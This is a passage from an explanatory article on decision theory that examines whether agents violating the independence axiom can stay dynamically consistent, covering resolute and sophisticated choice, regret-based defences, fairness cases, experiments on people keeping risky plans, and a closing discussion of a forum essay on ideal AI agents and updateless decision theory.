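Redescribing outcomes can reconcile the common choices with expected utility. Suppose an agent values money at its face value, but getting nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 hurts it as much as losing $1,500. G is then worth $3,200 minus 20% of $1,500, or $2,900, so the agent takes the sure $3,000. The one-stage choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000 includes no sure sum to turn down, so the lotteries are worth $750 and $800, and the agent takes the chance of $4,000. In the tree, the disappointment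 is possible again, so the G plan is worth a quarter of $2,900, or $725, against $750 for the F plan. The agent plans to take F and then takes it. It maximises expected utility throughout, because the G plan and the 20% lottery no longer have the same outcomes.

However, this method can reconcile almost anyone's preferences with independence. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, complains that one can always explain away a clash with the theory by saying that the agent faced a different problem. If every apparent violation of independence counts as evidence of a hidden difference between outcomes, no preferences can violate the axiom.

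The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting the strategy by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Faria considers this the most defensible version. It gives independence some content again, but the argument then depends on whether disappointment is a good enough reason to distinguish one "nothing" from another, which can't be decided from the axiom.

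Faria also argues that certainty and hope arise from all of an option's possible outcomes together, so it is a mistake to treat them as part of any single outcome. The theorem's setup illustrates some of this difficulty, because independence applies to every lottery one can build from the outcomes, including a 5% chance of "nothing, after turning down a sure $3,000" in a problem where nobody has offered a sure $3,000.

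### The case for and against reduction

When no time passes between the 25% draw and the 80% draw, a machine could make both together and show only the final result. The agent using Segal's method would pay to have this done, and seems to be paying only for a change in how the gamble is presented. Etchart-Vincent adds that most authors regard reduction as a necessary tool for calculating in decision trees. That gives analysts a good reason to want reduction, but it hardly shows that an agent who violates it is irrational.

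A gambler who enjoys an extra spin of the wheel presents a case against reduction. Faria defends a related attitude, hope, which can be understood as a preference for leaving uncertainty unresolved for longer. Faria uses a 1978 model by David Kreps and Evan Porteus, in which the value of an option can depend on when the uncertainty resolves. It gives up a form of reduction but keeps dynamic consistency and compound independence. But this kind of hope requires time to pass, so it does little to undermine a theorem about atemporal problems. The pleasure of an extra spin is harder to exclude. A defender of reduction could count the pleasure as part of the outcome, but that risks leaving this condition without content too.

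Bradley and Stefánsson raise a different objection in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, based on how chances are spread. In an example they take from the economist Peter Diamond, an official must give an indivisible good to Robbie or Bobbie, and thinks the two outcomes equally good. Many people would still prefer the official to toss a coin, although only one of the two can get the good either way. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by arguing that a chance has value in itself, and that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as the good.

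If that is right, an agent can have a reason to violate reduction. The two-stage G plan gives the agent an 80% chance of $4,000 in one case out of four and no chance in the other three, while a single draw gives it a 20% chance in all four. The overall probability is the same, but an agent that values each additional increase in chance less than the one before will prefer the single draw.

The same attitude causes problems for consequentialism. Suppose the coin has landed in Bobbie's favour. An official who ignores the past must choose between giving Bobbie the good and tossing a coin, and fairness seems to favour tossing again, and then again after that. An official who remembers that Robbie has had a fair chance can hand the good over. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that attitudes to chances can sometimes justify violating both conditions. The argument is most persuasive where two people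 have claims on the same good. A lone gambler has a less obvious reason to value a chance of $4,000 for anything other than the money, and Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether descriptions of outcomes should include chances.

### Which contingencies does the agent plan for?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, accepts both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, and argues that the conflict with non-expected utility comes from applying dynamic consistency to the wrong decision tree. Hill studies ambiguity, where the agent does not know all the probabilities.

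In Hill's example, an investor knows that a new drug has a one-third chance of performing regularly, but has no idea how the other two-thirds divide between good and bad performance. The investor can choose between these bets, with payoffs in millions of dollars:

| Bet | Regular | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| g₁ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| f₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| g₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The investor prefers g₁ to f₁ and f₂ to g₂, because g₁ and f₂ have known chances of winning. Now suppose the company will announce whether performance is bad. If it isn't, both choices are between betting on "regular" and betting on "good". Consequentialism then requires the investor to choose the same way in both cases, and dynamic consistency requires both original preferences to match that choice. They can't both match it, because one favors betting on "regular" and the other favors betting on "good".

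Hill replies that this works only if the investor expects exactly two possible announcements, "bad" and "not bad". An investor who thinks the company might also announce nothing has three contingencies to plan for. They could prefer f₁ after hearing "not bad" and g₁ after hearing nothing, so their original preference for g₁ would match their preference in one of these contingencies. Hill proves that if the investor does expect only the two announcements, dynamic consistency, properly formulated, restricts their beliefs to a kind that does not produce the troublesome preferences.

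This reply is hard to apply when the probabilities are known. An agent in the $3,000/$4,000 tree knows that there will be a 25% draw and that it will see the result. The theorem covers every tree, including those the agent understands perfectly. Hill's investor can also hold a range of probabilities, so the investor's beliefs could take a different form. In the Karni–Schmeidler setting, the probabilities are fixed, and the agent's unusual preferences come from how it weighs them.

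### Regret

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) offers a newer defence, which Hammond considers an advance on the 1988 article. It responds to a proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa that a person's behaviour is irrational if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of their choices. On that view, someone could study the independence axiom, see that they violate it and carry on without embarrassment. Hammond asks instead whether people would regret the consequences of their actions.

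In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage, who had found that his own preferences in the Allais paradox violated independence, told a story about a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference looks small. Then he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. In the same way, a drop from a 25% chance to a 20% chance may look small next to a drop from certainty.

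Hammond calls an agent's preferences "prerational" if some pattern of behaviour, covering every finite tree, would avoid every consequence that is predictably regrettable by those preferences. The paper proves that prerational preferences must be complete and transitive and must satisfy independence. The $3,000/$4,000 agent fails the test because it has something to regret whichever option it takes at the node. If it takes F, then over the whole tree it has a 25% chance of $3,000 when it could have had the 20% chance of $4,000 that it prefers. If it takes G, then from the node onwards it has an 80% chance of $4,000 when it could have had the $3,000 that it prefers.

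But both regrets depend on premises of the original argument. Taking G at the node is regrettable only if the agent should judge G there as if the tree had just begun, as consequentialism requires. Taking F is regrettable only if the F plan is no better than a one-stage 25% chance of $3,000, as reduction implies. An agent with constant tastes takes G and denies that this is a mistake, since it still ranks the options as parts of the lottery it faced at the start.

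Etchart-Vincent observes that one can also read the theorem in the opposite direction. Someone who is sure of dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction should give up the common preferences in the $3,000/$4,000 problem. But anyone who still finds those preferences reasonable after thinking them over can conclude that a rational agent need not satisfy all three conditions, though the theorem doesn't show which one to drop.

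## Can an agent break independence and still keep to its plans?

As the $3,000/$4,000 calculation showed, an agent that gives up consequentialism can keep reduction, violate independence and still do what it planned. Machina and McClennen give two well-known accounts of such an agent. Machina's agent never comes to want anything other than what it planned, while McClennen's may want something else when the time comes but keeps to the plan anyway. Lotito calls the two models "substantially equivalent" because they lead to the same choices, but they need different defences.

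### The mother and the coin

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) uses a story that Etchart-Vincent retells. A mother has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than simply hand it to either. This preference violates independence. Since she is indifferent between giving the gift to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, independence requires her to be indifferent to replacing Abigail with Benjamin in the 50:50 coin toss. But then Benjamin would get the gift however the coin landed, and she thinks that is worse than the original toss.

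She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin asks her to toss it again, but she tells him that he has had his chance. If she satisfied consequentialism, she would have to keep tossing, like the official in Diamond's example who ignores the past.

She can give this answer because she is still ranking whole lotteries. A plan to toss again if Abigail wins would give Benjamin a 75% chance, and she wanted the chances to be even. Machina's agent with "constant tastes" also ranks whole lotteries at every node. The option in the best plan therefore still ranks highest, and the agent needs no willpower to choose it. In Machina's view, a risk already run is "borne" but not irrelevant.

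The story is persuasive partly because it is about fairness. Gul and Lantto set it aside for that reason, suggesting that such cases may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Etchart-Vincent notes that other stories of Machina's involve motives such as satiation. One is about eating pizza, and the slices someone has already eaten can change how much they enjoy the next. It is harder to say how having escaped a 75% chance of nothing changes what $3,000 is worth to the agent.

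### McClennen's resolute chooser

McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* deals with agents who do feel tempted. Etchart-Vincent illustrates the idea with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail on. A naive Ulysses stays to listen and wrecks his ship, while a sophisticated one avoids the coast. The Ulysses of legend has himself tied to the mast, but a resolute Ulysses would listen and then leave without being tied up.

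Why would the later self cooperate? McClennen's answer is that both selves can gain from it. Take the earlier case in which the agent with the rank-dependent formula could have a sure $435 instead of entering the tree:

| What the agent does | Worth at the start | Worth after a lucky draw |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $435 | $435 | $435 |
| Enters and takes G | $444 | $2,667 |
| Enters and takes F | $429 | $3,000 |

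A sophisticated chooser takes the $435, as before. A resolute chooser enters and takes G. Its earlier self gains about $9, and its later self has a gamble worth $2,667 instead of $435. The later self could do better by taking F, but the earlier self would not have entered if it had expected that.

This argument fails without the $435 option. The sophisticated chooser then enters the tree and takes F, so the later self gets $3,000 without any resolve, and only the earlier self would gain from a commitment to G. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter on this theory, describes the plan as one the agent can defend both when making it and when carrying it out. An agent in the plain tree can't defend the G plan at the node. McClennen's argument therefore supports keeping to plans in some trees, whereas Machina's agent does so in all trees.

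Whether a resolute chooser counts as dynamically consistent depends on the definition. It passes Etchart-Vincent's test, which compares choices, but if it still prefers F at the node, it violates the theorem's condition on preferences. Jaffray (2013) models resolute choice this way in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*. Each self's preferences don't depend on the rest of the tree, and cooperation between the selves changes their choices but not their preferences.

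### Acting against a present preference

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with a money pump, and includes a section against resolute choice. A comment on the forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* summarises the objection as a dilemma. If the agent still prefers F at the node, it chooses what it likes less when it takes G. If it now prefers G, its success doesn't defend the preferences it had before.

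Machina's agent can reply that its preferences have not changed. It prefers F to G when offered the two outright, but it never preferred F as the last step of a lottery that began with a 25% draw. But this reply depends on the claim that risks already borne should still count, which a defender of consequentialism rejects.

McClennen's agent can reply that its policy leaves it better off, since an agent that always takes what it likes best at the node has to settle for the $435. But the agent already has this benefit by the time it reaches the node, and taking F then would not leave it with the $435 instead.

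Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, raises the same difficulty about intentions. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and they would be paid before it is time to drink. They know that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to. An agent that foresees having no reason to take G may be equally unable to resolve to take it. Etchart-Vincent adds, following Jon Elster, that people can't reach some states of mind, such as sleep or spontaneity, by trying to, and that resolution may be one of them.

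Etchart-Vincent considers both arguments too strong and answers them with George Ainslie's account of private rules. On this account, breaking a rule once makes it easier to break again, so every temptation puts the whole rule at risk. This is a plausible account of how people keep resolutions, but it works by making F worse for the agent. If taking F would do damage to the agent's trust in itself worth more than $333 to the agent (the difference between $3,000 and $2,667), even an agent that satisfies consequentialism would take G. In a tree with a single decision and nothing afterwards, the agent has no such trust to protect.

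### Comparing whole plans

An agent that gives up consequentialism can't fold back in the usual way, so it may have to compare whole plans. Suppose a tree has 20 decision nodes on separate branches, with two options at each. Folding back takes 20 comparisons, but there are more than a million whole plans. Jaffray warns that comparing them all may be impractical even in medium-sized problems.

Jaffray asks less of the selves. A plan is dominated if another available plan pays at least as much whatever happens, and more in some cases. Each self promises only to take steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent removes all other steps from the tree and folds back what remains. This protects it from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. But steps from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one, so Jaffray also describes a procedure in which the selves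 cooperate more closely. The agent again works backwards, but keeps only combinations of steps that belong to the same undominated plan. It may not end up with the plan it liked best at the start, but the plan it follows is undominated.

### Which preferences fit this approach?

Gul and Lantto accept Machina's case against consequentialism and look for weaker conditions that a reasonable agent should satisfy. They propose three and prove that each is equivalent to betweenness, provided the agent's choices maximise a continuous ranking of lotteries that favours better prizes. Betweenness means that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Such an agent's indifference curves on the three-prize graph are straight but need not be parallel.

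Machina's mother violates betweenness because she is indifferent between the two children but prefers the coin toss. The agent with the rank-dependent formula also violates it. That agent is indifferent between G, the 80% chance of $4,000, and a sure $2,667, but values a 50:50 mixture of the two at only $2,515.

This leads to odd behaviour in a tree. Suppose the agent can take $2,667 immediately or toss a coin. Heads gives it G, and tails lets it choose between G and $2,667. Planning to take the money after tails gives it the mixture, worth $2,515, while planning to take G after tails gives it G either way, worth $2,667. So if the coin lands tails, an agent following Machina's approach refuses $2,667, although it would have been content with that sum at the start and can still have it. Gul and Lantto's "weak consequentialism" rules this out. They argue that the agent has no reason for disappointment,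 because its best option is still available, and no reason for elation, because it has no new options.

Their second condition is that the agent can combine choices on separate branches from plans that are tied for best. Suppose a commuter finds two plans equally good and no plan better: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must then be just as good. The third condition is that the agent maximises expected utility within any one tree, although it may use different utility functions in different trees.

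An agent can satisfy all three conditions and still violate independence. One example is an agent that averages its possible payoffs by probability but gives double weight to any chance of getting nothing. It values a chance p of $x at p·x/(2−p), as under the rank-dependent formula, so it also prefers F to G outright and the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. Unlike the rank-dependent formula, however, it values the 50:50 mixture of G and $2,667 at $2,667, as betweenness requires.

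In each tree, this agent's choices maximise expected utility on a scale set by the value of its best plan. An outcome's utility is its payoff minus that value, with the result doubled for "nothing". The best plan is worth $3,000 when the agent can have F or G outright and $444 in the tree that starts with the 25% draw:

| | F or G outright | After the 25% draw |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of nothing | −6,000 | −889 |
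| Utility of $3,000 | 0 | 2,556 |
| Utility of $4,000 | 1,000 | 3,556 |
| Expected utility of F | 0 | 2,556 |
| Expected utility of G | −400 | 2,667 |

The agent takes F in the first case and G in the second, as it planned. Once it has the right scale, it can fold back the tree as usual. Gul and Lantto show how to find a suitable scale: try a value halfway between the best and worst payoffs, calculate expected utilities, and halve the range again. If payoffs run from nothing to $4,000, the only options left after 12 rounds are worth within a dollar of the best.

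It is also hard to decide where the tree begins. Most people have already run many risks. If Machina's agent counts them all, its current decision affects only a small part of the whole lottery, and its choices may come close to expected utility, as they do when the chance of reaching a node is very small. Segal showed in 1997 that this need not happen, but his result requires the updated preferences to have one straight indifference curve, though the others can take any shape. One explanation is that, to keep to a plan, an agent only needs to know which options are better or worse than the planned one, not how the rejected options rank among themselves. Segal connects the result to reference points, the levels from which people measure gains and losses.

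### Do people keep to their plans?

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues compared people's plans for taking risks with what they later did in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2025). Their 2023 working paper covers 187,521 customers of an online broker that required traders to set a gain and a loss at which each position would close automatically, and let them change these limits later. Of these traders, 46% most often planned to accept a smaller loss than gain, and 32% most often planned the reverse. But traders most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing money, and most often sold before reaching the gain limit when it was gaining.

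Traders may have learned something from the price changes, so the researchers also ran experiments with fair 50:50 gambles, in which a win or loss reveals nothing about the next round. The main experiment had 295 online participants. One group of 99 could stake 50 cents a round for up to 26 rounds, deciding each time whether to continue. Another 99 first set binding limits on their losses and gains. Of those who chose to gamble, 84% planned a smaller loss limit than gain limit. In the group that decided round by round, people who started gambling were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it.

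People were also 13 percentage points more likely to start gambling if they could bind themselves to their limits, which suggests that some foresaw the problem. Heimer and colleagues find that the results best fit a version of cumulative prospect theory, which combines rank-dependent weights with gains and losses measured from a reference point.

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested the two conditions against each other with 157 people in Rotterdam. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each colour had as many odd cards as even ones. Participants chose a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67 cards, whatever the proportions.

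Participants then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. For someone who dislikes unknown odds, blue or yellow alone is now less attractive than red, which has a known 33% chance. Keeping the original colour satisfies dynamic consistency. To test consequentialism, the researchers compared the new choice with a one-stage bet on a similar bag.

Of the 51 participants who disliked unknown odds, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among those who had first chosen a blue-and-yellow combination, 17 switched to red and four kept their colour. However, the differences in expected winnings were only about five cents, and participants did not know that they would get to choose again, so they could not make a resolution in advance.

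An experiment closer to the mother's problem gave a different result. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found that people most often chose fair chances beforehand, then switched to the fairer outcome once they knew the result. To see whether participants regarded the switch as a lapse, the researchers tested whether participants wanted to commit themselves and what they planned to do in each case. According to *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, a presentation of the study, the results strongly support the view that people followed a consistent plan but violated consequentialism.

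None of these experiments settles what a rational agent would do, because someone who abandons a plan may have been wrong to adopt it or wrong to drop it. Heimer and colleagues acknowledge that psychological biases may influence both plans and later choices, but they favour plans as the measure of people's interests on the basis of a separate experiment.

### The debate about ideal and artificial agents

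*On The Independence Axiom*, published on the forum LessWrong, applies this dispute to ideal agents and AI. Much reasoning about AI safety assumes that a sufficiently rational machine would maximise expected utility. The author replies that an agent can avoid money pumps by keeping to its plans and giving up consequentialism. The author originally presented sophisticated choice as another way to avoid them, but accepted Elliott Thornley's correction that sophisticated choosers can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, which is the usual definition of being money-pumped. When a commenter complained that the essay neglected Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice, the author answered that an agent can care about the whole course of events at every node, so that it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. This is close to Machina's position, and it too requires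 that branches that can no longer occur still matter to the agent.

The essay also draws a connection to updateless decision theory, a proposal for how an ideal agent should choose. An updateless agent chooses a policy covering everything it might observe, and keeps caring about possibilities that its observations rule out. In a 2022 comment quoted in the essay, the researcher Scott Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation "a mistake" because every argument for it that Garrabrant knew of assumes that agents stop caring about those possibilities. Updateless agents reject consequentialism, but they need not violate independence, because an agent can still rank whole policies by expected utility. Another commenter recalled that questions about independence helped inspire the theory, but that its first write-up still used expected utility as a placeholder when dealing with uncertainty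 about mathematics.
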